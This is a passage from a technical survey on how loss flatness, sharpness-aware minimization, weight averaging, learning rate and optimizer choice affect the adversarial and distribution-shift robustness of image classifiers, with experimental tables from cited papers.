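Sharpness falls because the sum in the formula shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident, whether or not its prediction is right. If the features have the same size, a confident error is therefore as flat as a confident correct answer. Single-step FGSM often stops in the sharp region, so someone who tested only FGSM could wrongly conclude that adversarial examples are always sharp.

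Adversarial training delayed the fall in sharpness. Networks trained against attacks with a radius above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions during a 20-step attack of radius 12/255. Walter and colleagues found flat regions around adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks too when they used 50 steps and a radius of 24/255. They found a weaker pattern in three language models and attribute this to weaker attacks on text.

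These measurements are of flatness at the attacked input, not at the trained solution, so they don't show that flat solutions are more vulnerable. They do show that a flat loss around an input is no evidence that the network classifies it correctly. A follow-up, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2026), uses the relative flatness of the penultimate layer to bound how much the loss can vary near an input, and proves that flatness implies local but not global robustness. Robustness farther from the input requires the loss to curve sharply as inputs leave the region where real data lie.

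## Training for flatness directly

Sharpness-aware minimization and weight averaging, two methods for finding flat solutions, improve some kinds of robustness. That would be expected if flatness makes networks robust, but the gains don't track flatness closely, and both methods have other effects that could explain them.

### How sharpness-aware minimization works

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2020. Instead of the loss at the current weights, it tries to minimize the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

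$$\min_w \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho} L(w+\Delta)$$

Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the batch loss at the current weights $w$.
2. Move uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $\tilde w = w + \rho\, g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient at $\tilde w$.
4. Return to $w$ and take a normal downhill step, but with the gradient from $\tilde w$.

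Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derive these steps from two simplifications. Step 2 treats the loss as linear near $w$, and step 4 ignores that the uphill move depends on $w$. SAM needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation required for training. The usual radius is 0.05, according to *1st-Order Magic* (2024).

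SAM's uphill step of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\rho\|\nabla_w L\|$, so SAM roughly minimizes $L + \rho\|\nabla_w L\|$. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) describes this link to gradient penalties. Ordinary gradient descent has a weaker implicit penalty, $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_w L\|^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.05$ and a gradient of length 0.1, SAM's penalty is 0.005 and gradient descent's is 0.00025. Wen (2022) proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that SAM with random batches penalizes a different kind of sharpness than SAM with the full dataset.

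SAM can lower sharpness without making a network more robust. If training starts at $a = 5$ and $b = 0.2$ in the two-weight model $f(x) = abx$ from the previous section, each SAM step with a small learning rate multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by about $1-2\eta\rho^2$. The weights slowly approach $a = b = 1$ and sharpness falls from 25 to 2, but the function stays close to $f(x) = x$ throughout. In the model with two identical features, SAM moves both weights equally, just as gradient descent does, so it can't correct the fragile solution (10.5, −9.5).

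### Adversarial accuracy without adversarial training

In deep networks, SAM does raise adversarial accuracy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer ResNet with several methods and attacked it with AutoAttack at an L2 radius of 32/255. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
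|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training, L2 radius 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

On CIFAR-10, SAM with $\rho = 0.4$ was 20.1 points more accurate than SGD under attack but only 0.2 points more accurate on clean images, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the gain. Large logits can weaken some attacks, but they can't explain the gain either, because AutoAttack doesn't depend on their scale. The paper's headline result, a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, compares SAM with Adam, and the gain over SGD is 14 points.

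However, the attack's L2 radius of 32/255, about 0.125, is only a quarter of the usual 0.5, and accuracy can fall quickly as the radius grows. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested CIFAR-10 models with ten-step PGD. When the L-infinity radius rose from 1/255 to 2/255, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 8.9% with SGD and from 56.1% to 15.6% with SAM at $\rho = 0.4$. Little accuracy would probably remain at the standard radius of 8/255.

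Both papers suggest SAM as a lower-compute substitute for adversarial training when a developer can't accept a loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, though, mild adversarial training lowers clean accuracy very little. When Wei and colleagues trained against L2 attacks of radius 16/255, the network reached 94.5% clean accuracy, almost the same as SAM's 94.7%, and kept 82.2% and 61.7% under the two L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-100, the same training gave lower clean accuracy than SAM (74.8% against 78.7%) but higher accuracy under attack at radius 1/255 (52.8% against 28.3%). SAM also needs much less computation, since ten-step adversarial training takes about ten times as much as ordinary training.

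The size of SAM's advantage is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\rho$ but only one learning rate for SGD, and tuning SGD for robustness might have narrowed the gap. The most robust SAM networks used $\rho = 0.5$, ten times the usual radius. On other architectures, the gains under AutoAttack were much smaller, at 2.4 points for a wide ResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. For $\rho = 0.3$ on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack is 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The lower value is more plausible because accuracy under ordinary PGD, usually a weaker attack, was only 53.5% at the same radius.

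The advantage also didn't extend to every kind of altered input. On nine types of corruption from CIFAR-10-C, SGD averaged 34.91% accuracy and SAM with $\rho = 0.3$ averaged 32.60%, although SAM had higher clean accuracy. Two variants of SAM reached about 36.5%. The ranking is weak evidence because all of these scores are surprisingly low for networks with about 95% clean accuracy. On film reviews, however, SAM lowered the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

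Researchers also use SAM within adversarial training, as Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*.

### Weight averaging for new domains

Another way to find flat solutions is to average the weights from many points in one training run. SGD and Adam tend to end near the edge of a flat region and keep moving around it, so the average can lie closer to the centre. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to domain generalization, where the test data come from a domain absent from training, as in the PACS benchmark.

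An earlier method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), averages a few snapshots taken at fixed intervals. SWAD averages the weights after every step, starting when the validation loss stops improving and ending when it has clearly risen. The table compares the methods on PACS and on the mean of five benchmarks, with Adam as the underlying optimizer:

| Method | PACS, training domains | PACS, new domain | Five benchmarks, new domain |
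|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.6% | 85.3% | 64.2% |
| SAM | 97.4% | 85.5% | 64.5% |
| SWA | 97.3% | 86.5% | 65.6% |
| SWAD | 97.7% | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| SAM and SWAD | | | 65.5% |

Cha and colleagues report that SWAD gains 3.6 points over an earlier published baseline of 63.3% for ordinary training. Their own rerun of ordinary training reached 64.2%, mostly because they trained three times as long on the largest benchmark, and SWAD's gain over that rerun is 2.7 points.

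SWAD's gain doesn't seem to come only from higher accuracy on the training domains. CutMix, a data augmentation method, reached 97.6% on those domains, about the same as SWAD, but only 83.8% on the new domain. On ImageNet, SWAD raised clean accuracy from 76.5% to 77.0% and accuracy on artistic renditions from 36.7% to 38.8%.

A later, independent test in *Ensemble of Averages* (2021) supports the gain from averaging. Its simpler moving average came within 0.4 points of SWAD on the same five benchmarks, and averaging helped more when the network was pretrained on a larger dataset.

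SAM has a weaker record on shifted data. On PACS, Naganuma and colleagues found that SAM was more accurate in-distribution (97.54%) than SGD with momentum (96.79%) or Adam (96.78%). On the new domain, SAM scored 86.65%, slightly below SGD with momentum (87.03%) but above Adam (83.94%).

Schapiro and Zhao found a larger advantage when they compared SAM with Adam on four shifts. They reported an average relative gain of 4.76%, or 3.4 percentage points. Most of it came from one task, in which they brightened images of handwritten digits. They ran SAM at ten times Adam's learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAM's uphill step. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) likewise reports that SAM does much better than SGD on shifted data.

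### Is flatness responsible for the gains?

Cha and colleagues support their method with a theorem that gives an upper bound on the error on a new domain. The bound is the sum of the worst training loss near the current weights, a measure of how much the domains differ, and a statistical term. For domains as different as photos and sketches, the second term alone is about 1, the highest possible loss, so the theorem guarantees nothing in such cases.

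*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) tested the flatness explanation. It trained networks on three image styles from OfficeHome and evaluated them on artworks. SAM and weight averaging produced similarly flat solutions, measured by the trace of the Hessian, and combining them produced even flatter ones. But averaging alone was the most accurate on the artworks. This agrees with the table above, where adding SAM to SWAD lowered accuracy.

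Averaging weights may instead work like an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. When the sets of weights are close together, a network with their average gives roughly the average of their outputs, so errors that differ between them partly cancel. Cha and colleagues themselves suggest that SAM makes the weights less diverse, so fewer errors would cancel. Averaging also doesn't always flatten the loss. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) found that SAM flattened it in image-generating diffusion models but averaging didn't.

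The best-tested alternative to flatness as an explanation for SAM's benefits is that SAM changes which features a network learns. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) trained networks on data with an easy and a hard cue, then fitted a new linear classifier to each network's features to measure how well those features represented each cue. On CelebA, SAM lowered the error for the hard cue from 20.9% to 15.1%, while ordinary test error fell only from 4.7% to 4.3%. Error for the hard cue was also lower with SAM on three other datasets, though on Waterbirds the difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

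A toy model shows how the uphill step can cause this. Suppose a network adds an easy-cue score and a hard-cue score, each with a weight of 1, and positive scores favour the correct class. One example scores 4 on the easy cue and −1 on the hard cue, and another scores −1 and 4. Both have a margin of 3, so under SGD their gradients have the same factor $1-p_y = 0.047$. If the network relies mostly on the easy cue, the uphill step lowers the easy cue's weight more, say to 0.5, and the hard cue's to 0.9. The margins become 1.1 and 3.1, and the factors become 0.25 and 0.043. The first example, for which the hard cue favours the wrong class, now has almost six times the influence of the second. The lower weight on the easy cue also slows further learning of that cue.

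Springer and colleagues tested both effects on synthetic data in which a straight line separates the classes in one pair of coordinates and a spiral separates them in another. They simplified SAM so that the uphill step changed only the last layer. They then removed the uphill step and imposed each effect directly. Either effect alone improved learning of the spiral, and together they matched the simplified SAM. The benefit can therefore arise without an explicit search for flatness, although the resulting networks may still have been flatter.

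Better learning of hard cues could explain gains on shifted data, but it doesn't directly explain gains under attack, since an additional feature can make a network easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues instead argue that SAM shifts weight towards robust features. Their model has one strong feature that matches the label with probability $p$ and $d$ weak features with an average size of $m$ and a standard deviation of 1. If the weak features each have a weight of 1, the best weight on the strong feature is:

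$$w^* = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2m}$$

Adversarial training with an L-infinity radius $r$ replaces $m$ with $m-r$, while SAM multiplies $w^*$ by about $1+\tfrac23\rho^2$. With $p = 0.9$, $m = 0.1$ and $r = 0.05$, adversarial training doubles the weight from 11 to 22, while SAM with $\rho = 0.1$ raises it by 0.7%. The SAM figure is an overestimate because the derivation drops a factor that depends on $d$. The corrected multiplier is $1+\rho^2/(3d)$, which raises the weight by only 0.003% with 100 weak features. The model predicts the right direction, but the effect is too small to explain a 20-point gain.

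SAM might also reduce input sensitivity more directly. Its penalty on the weight gradient limits the input gradient through the first-layer inequality in the previous section, if the gradients of different examples don't cancel. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study by Baek and colleagues that links SAM's tolerance of wrong training labels to regularization of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives. Testing whether this also explains SAM's robustness to attacks would require comparing SAM with a direct penalty on input gradients at equal clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues measured neither sharpness nor input gradients in their main experiments.

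Recent attempts to isolate the effect of flatness have studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on test data. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) found that flatness can speed up this transition but doesn't determine whether it happens. This result is about ordinary test accuracy, not robustness.

Penalizing a measure of flatness during training doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of flatness either. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines an approximation to relative sharpness that an earlier grokking study used as a penalty. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged but can make this measure arbitrarily large. In 45 paired tests, networks that started with identical predictions made different predictions after one training step with the penalty.

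Opazo also found an error in the robustness bound of *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. The bound assumes that if the average gradient over the training data is zero, each example's gradient is zero. Suppose three training examples have the same input, $x = 1$, but two belong to one class and one to the other. At the best fit, their gradients cancel without being zero. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss on a majority-class example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the bound. When Opazo perturbed the learned features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets, the loss rose by more than the chosen limit of 0.10 for 24% of the radii calculated from flatness alone.

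## Learning rate, type of attack and spurious cues

Zimmer and Karame compared transfer attacks with query attacks and found that the same change in learning rate can make a network more robust to one and less robust to the other.

### Opposite effects on transfer and query attacks

Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD. They changed one setting at a time from defaults of a 0.1 learning rate, 0.0005 weight decay, 0.9 momentum and a batch size of 128. They tested single networks and groups of three, five or seven networks whose logits they averaged. In some groups, each network trained on its own share of the data.

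Both attacks had an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten substitutes with various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attack was the random search from AutoAttack, limited to 500 queries. Each cell below gives clean accuracy / accuracy under the transfer attack / accuracy under the query attack:

| Setting changed | Single network | Three networks with separate data |
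|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% / 48% / 13% | 75% / 62% / 20% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% / 31% / 20% | 83% / 66% / 32% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 93% / 1% / 22% | 90% / 30% / 36% |
| None (learning rate 0.1) | 95% / 0% / 26% | 92% / 7% / 48% |
| Learning rate 0.4 | 93% / 0% / 26% | 92% / 2% / 44% |
| Weight decay 0.000001 | 88% / 16% / 27% | 82% / 64% / 35% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 79% / 11% / 16% | 86% / 7% / 32% |
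| Momentum 0.8 | 95% / 0% / 28% | 91% / 24% / 44% |
| Momentum 0.99 | 84% / 4% / 17% | 88% / 4% / 32% |
| Batch size 32 | 94% / 0% / 36% | 93% / 1% / 48% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 91% / 27% / 28% | 79% / 66% / 34% |

The paper reports gains of "up to 64%" against transfer attacks and "up to 28%" against query attacks, both in percentage points. Lowering the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 2% to 66%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 raised accuracy under the query attack from 20% to 48%, while clean accuracy rose from 75% to 92%.

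Clean accuracy can't explain the transfer result, because it moved in the opposite direction. It explains only part of the query result, since accuracy under the query attack was 27% of clean accuracy at the lowest learning rate and 52% at a learning rate of 0.1.

When clean accuracy is similar, the effect of learning rate on robustness depends on whether the attack targets a group of networks or a single one. In groups of five networks trained on separate data, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.4 raised clean accuracy from 89% to 90% but cut accuracy under the transfer attack from 45% to 6%. For single networks, learning rates of 0.01 and 0.4 gave the same clean accuracy, and accuracy differed by only one point under the transfer attack and four under the query attack. The four-point difference could easily be noise, since single networks with the default settings scored between 26%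 and 34% under the query attack in different experiments.

Lower weight decay, lower momentum and larger batches mostly acted like a lower learning rate against transfer attacks. For three networks with separate data, doubling the batch size from 128 to 256 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 5% to 44% and lowered clean accuracy by only one point. The effects on query attacks were less regular. Momentum made little difference until 0.99, where both robustness and clean accuracy fell, as they did with very strong weight decay.

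On ImageNet, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered accuracy under the transfer attack from 20% to 11% and raised it under the query attack from 12% to 34%. Both changes went in the same direction as on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy also rose from 47% to 69%, so the network trained with the low learning rate was a much worse classifier.

### Why smoothness helps against one attack and hurts against the other

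Zimmer and Karame call a network smooth if its loss has low curvature with respect to the input. Suppose an attacker must raise the loss by 1, and the loss initially rises at a rate of 1 per unit of distance. With no curvature, the attacker must move the input by 1. With a curvature of 4, the loss rises by $s + 2s^2$ over a distance $s$, so moving the input by 0.5 is enough. An attacker therefore needs a larger perturbation to fool a smoother network, and larger perturbations are harder to find with limited queries.

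The effect of a transfer attack also depends on the angle between the target's input gradient and the substitute's, so a less smooth target can be less vulnerable to transfer attacks than a smooth one but more vulnerable to direct attacks. Suppose a smooth target's gradient has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the substitute's, while a less smooth target's gradient has length 3 and a similarity of 0.05. A small transfer attack of radius $r$ raises the smooth target's loss by about $0.25r$ and the less smooth target's by about $0.15r$. An attacker who knew the targets' own gradients could raise these losses by about $r$ and $3r$.

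Zimmer and Karame measured this similarity using a fixed substitute trained at a learning rate of 0.1. The median was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and approached zero as the learning rate fell. They also give an upper bound on the probability that an adversarial example fools both the substitute $F$ and the target $G$:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F}{D_F} + \frac{\xi_G}{D_G}, \qquad D = \ell - rB\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big) - \kappa r^2$$

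For each model, $\xi$ is the average loss, $\ell$ is the lowest loss that any wrong label would give, $B$ is the maximum length of the input gradient, and $\kappa$ is the highest input curvature. $S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. The bound holds only for radii small enough to keep both denominators positive.

Zimmer and Karame conclude that the bound falls when the target becomes less smooth. But a higher $\kappa$ shrinks the denominator, which raises the bound. The bound can fall only if $S$ drops enough to compensate, and $S$ has little influence. With the measured medians, lowering $S$ from 0.25 to 0 reduces the factor in large brackets from 1.79 to 1.71, and a 5% increase in $B$ would cancel that. The measured gradient similarities therefore support the explanation better than the bound does.

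The argument linking hyperparameters to smoothness also assumes that sharpness in the weights rises and falls with curvature in the inputs. Zimmer and Karame checked this assumption across learning rates on 100 CIFAR-10 images, but it did not hold across batch sizes in experiments by Yao and colleagues.

### A ranking needs a named attacker

Among the single networks in the table, the one trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 is the most robust to the transfer attack and the least robust to the query attack, so whether it is more robust than the default network depends on the attack. The effect of batch size also depends on the attack. Large batches made networks more vulnerable to the white-box attack of Yao and colleagues, but here they protected against transfer attacks.

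A network that scores well under the query attack may still fail against an attacker with more queries or with access to the gradients. Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had less than 1% accuracy under a white-box attack at half this radius.

Scores under transfer attacks also depend on the substitute models. All ten substitutes used default settings, so a target with an unusual learning rate differed from them in training recipe as well as smoothness. An attacker who guessed the recipe could train substitutes the same way, which might remove some of the protection. Training both targets and substitutes at several learning rates would test this.

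Tuning can improve robustness to transfer attacks without reducing robustness to query attacks. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of the four hyperparameters for each type of target. The best single network used a learning rate of 0.13, batches of 1,024 and very low weight decay. Its accuracy was 87% on clean data, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. The averages in the earlier runs were 92%, 8% and 28%, but comparing the best of 100 trials with an average exaggerates the gain. Adversarial training was much more robust, with 69% accuracy under the transfer attack, 68% under the query attack and 86% on clean data, though it needs far more computation.

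### Large learning rates and spurious cues

A high learning rate can also make a network rely less on spurious cues. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, used datasets in which a hard feature always predicts the label and an easy cue usually does. They trained networks with SGD at a constant learning rate until training accuracy reached 100%, then tested them on images where the cue was unrelated to the label. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy of a ResNet-18 across learning rates from 0.001 to between 0.1 and 0.5:

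| Dataset | Reliable feature | Spurious cue | Training images where the cue is wrong | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit shape | Digit colour | 2.5% | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | 2.5% | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photo | Digit | 10% | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of corruption | 10% | 35.2% | 47.8% |

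Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable. Such differences would be barely visible in the networks' in-distribution accuracy. If both Colored MNIST networks correctly classify every image with a matching colour, their in-distribution accuracies would be about 99.1% and 99.8%.

The size of the effect depends on the network. On Double MNIST, a ResNet-50 ranged from 42.0% to 95.7%, whereas a fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR stayed between 35.2% and 35.4%. When Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA with AdamW, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

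MNIST-CIFAR is a ten-class version of Dominoes, the dataset on which Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam. Their SGD learning rate was at the bottom of the range here, which may explain some of Adam's advantage.

### Confident errors or gradient noise?

Because of simplicity bias, a network first learns the easy cue and misclassifies the examples where that cue fails. Barsbey and colleagues argue that a high learning rate makes the logits grow quickly at this stage, so the network makes these errors with high confidence and the misclassified examples dominate the gradient.

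For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 images in two classes, and 25 of them are exceptions. If the margin is 1 on the ordinary images and −1 on the exceptions, the factors $1-p_y$ that weight each image's gradient add up to 262 for the ordinary images and 18 for the exceptions. If all logits grow fivefold, the sums become 6.5 and 24.8. The exceptions' share of the total weight rises from 6.5% to 79%, although the network still predicts the same classes.

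In the experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that exceptions contributed in any training batch. This correlation doesn't prove that confident errors caused the improvement. Barsbey and colleagues prove that the gradients from these errors mainly change the part of the network that uses the cue, but the proof assumes that the part using the reliable feature has already stopped changing.

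Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, confirm that larger learning rates reduce reliance on spurious cues and find that smaller batches do too. Full-batch gradient descent did not have this benefit and could increase reliance on the cue. Confident errors alone do not easily explain this, since exceptions can dominate the full-batch loss as well. Mirzaie and colleagues attribute the effect to SGD's implicit regularization and prove it for linear models.

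We can see the role of noise by treating SGD as penalizing the average squared gradient of its batches. Suppose 2.5% of examples have a gradient of 1 and the rest have a gradient of 0, as when a network relies on a cue. With random batches of 10, the average squared gradient is 0.0031. If every example instead had a gradient of 0.025, the full gradient would be the same, but the average squared gradient would be only 0.0006. With batches of 1,000, the two values are almost equal, so the penalty barely favours the more even solution.

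*The Silent Helper* likewise reports that stronger implicit regularization improves worst-group accuracy, and that better overall generalization doesn't fully explain the gain. However, according to *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, a middle range of initial learning rates makes networks focus on the most relevant features, and both smaller and larger rates do worse.

*Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* shows for a linear task that maximizing the margin can make a model depend more on the spurious cue than on the reliable feature. If large learning rates helped by keeping networks away from the maximum-margin solution, they should make losses on ordinary images and exceptions more equal. Barsbey and colleagues instead found slightly less equal losses on Colored MNIST and much less equal ones on Double MNIST.

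It may also matter when in training the learning rate is high. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the spurious cue competes with the reliable feature and eventually suppresses it. When Barsbey and colleagues trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a high learning rate had nearly its full effect on accuracy within the first 1,000 steps.

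### Comparison with batch size and weight decay

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings one at a time. The table shows the best ResNet-18 accuracy on test images where the cue was unrelated to the label. Adaptive SAM is a version of SAM that scales its uphill step to the size of the weights:

| What varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
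| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| L2 penalty | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Adaptive SAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| L2 penalty, with a high learning rate | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

All the other methods except adaptive SAM on MNIST-CIFAR scored within three points of a high learning rate. These are oracle results, and momentum isn't fully separate from the learning rate because it also lengthens the steps. Adding an L2 penalty to a high learning rate gave the best results, but *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work as Intended?* finds that regularization can suppress the reliable features along with the spurious ones.

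The learning rate had a clearer advantage in compressibility. Barsbey and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of a network's filters and measured how much of its accuracy remained. On Colored MNIST, varying the learning rate gave a best average of 80%, compared with 76% for the L2 penalty, 66% for batch size and 52% for adaptive SAM.

Compressibility may reduce adversarial robustness. A layer with singular values of 0.71 and 0.71 scales any change in its input by at most 0.71. A more compressible layer of the same overall size, with values of 0.99 and 0.14, scales changes in one direction by 0.99, which an attacker can exploit. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial accuracy fell as they made networks more compressible, even with adversarial training. Their main experiments used penalties and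 low-rank layers to increase compressibility, not the learning rate. A high learning rate could therefore protect a network from spurious cues while making it easier to attack, though Zimmer and Karame's query results suggest that its smoothing effect can outweigh the harm from compressibility.

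## Optimizer choice in adversarial training

Adversarial training makes robustness part of the training loss instead of leaving it to the side effects of the optimizer. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r} L(w;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

For each batch, an inner step attacks the images, usually with PGD, to find the changes $\delta_i$ that raise the loss most. The optimizer is used only in the outer step, which then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

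### Does the optimizer still matter?

In the two-feature model from the introduction, ordinary training can end at (0.5, 0.5) or at (10.5, −9.5), because both fit perfectly. Under an L2 attack of radius $r$, half the squared error becomes:

$$\tfrac12\big(|1-w_1-w_2| + r\|w\|_2\big)^2$$

With $r = 0.1$, this loss is 0.0025 at the first solution and 1.0 at the second. For any radius below $\sqrt2$, (0.5, 0.5) is the only minimum, so the starting point no longer affects the solution. Khoury proved that L2 adversarial training of linear regression has a single minimum at every radius except one (here $\sqrt2$), and that any reasonable optimizer finds that minimum.

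Deep networks have no such guarantee. Their loss has many minima and is computed only on the training images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. It resisted PGD on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. With ordinary training, the gap in clean accuracy is below 10 points. Optimizers can therefore differ in how much robustness they reach on the training set and in how much of it carries over to new images.

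### Noisier gradients

The outer step's gradients are also noisier in adversarial training. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2022) tracked the size and variance of the gradients on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found that both were higher than in ordinary training. When the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01, both fell in ordinary training but rose in adversarial training.

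One possible reason is the factor $1-p_y$ in the cross-entropy gradient, which becomes about 40 times as large if an attack cuts an image's logit margin from 5 to 1. The attack keeps moving images back towards the decision boundary, so their gradients don't fade as they do in ordinary training.

Dabouei and colleagues argue that this should hinder SGD with momentum, because its convergence guarantee weakens as gradient variance grows. They propose clipping, which shrinks any image's gradient longer than a fixed limit, and report that it improves adversarial accuracy and reduces overfitting. Exact clipping raises the time per step from 0.60 to 5.06 seconds. A faster approximation takes 0.83 seconds by estimating the length of each image's weight gradient from its input gradient, since the two are strongly correlated.

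### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, more passes through the data rarely do much harm. In adversarial training they do. Rice and colleagues found that adversarial accuracy on test images jumps just after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while the adversarial loss on training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives accuracy under PGD:

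| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best values are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues picked them on the test set. Smoother learning rate schedules didn't prevent the decline, and their best values were lower than those from a sudden cut.

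Stopping early improved plain adversarial training as much as years of changes to the training method did. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training stopped at its best point had 43.2% error. TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a published error of 43.4%, which also depended on stopping early. Comparing optimizers at the end of training therefore partly measures how fast each one overfits.

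### SGD against Adam

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang and colleagues compared optimizers on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, using the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD. WRN-34-10 is a wide ResNet with 34 layers:

| Network | Optimizer | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD with momentum | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 83.20% | 48.87% | 44.04% |
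| ResNet-18 | AdamW | 81.68% | 46.58% | 42.39% |
| WRN-34-10 | SGD with momentum | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-10 | SGD, weight decay cut to a fifth | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | Adam | 81.00% | 52.54% | 46.52% |
| WRN-34-10 | AdamW | 80.72% | 50.32% | 45.79% |

On ResNet-18, Adam was slightly more accurate than SGD on clean images but 4.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack, so lower clean accuracy can't explain its lower robustness. Variation between random seeds probably can't either, since accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points when Pang and colleagues trained a TRADES network five times. The result also conflicts with the simplest reading of the noise argument, in which noisy gradients should hinder SGD, because SGD was the more robust optimizer.

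Tuning could explain much of the gap. Adam and AdamW used a single learning rate, 0.0001, and the paper gives no separate weight decay for them. If AdamW used SGD's coefficient of 0.0005, decay shrank the weights by a fraction of $5\times10^{-8}$ per step, compared with at least $5\times10^{-5}$ under SGD. Cutting SGD's coefficient from 0.0005 to 0.0001 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points and clean accuracy by only 0.2, which left SGD level with Adam. A fair test would try stronger weight decay values for AdamW.

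Low weight decay also makes robust overfitting start sooner, but this doesn't fully explain the loss of robustness. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate earlier, just before overfitting began, networks with low decay reached the same clean accuracy as those with higher decay but were still less robust.

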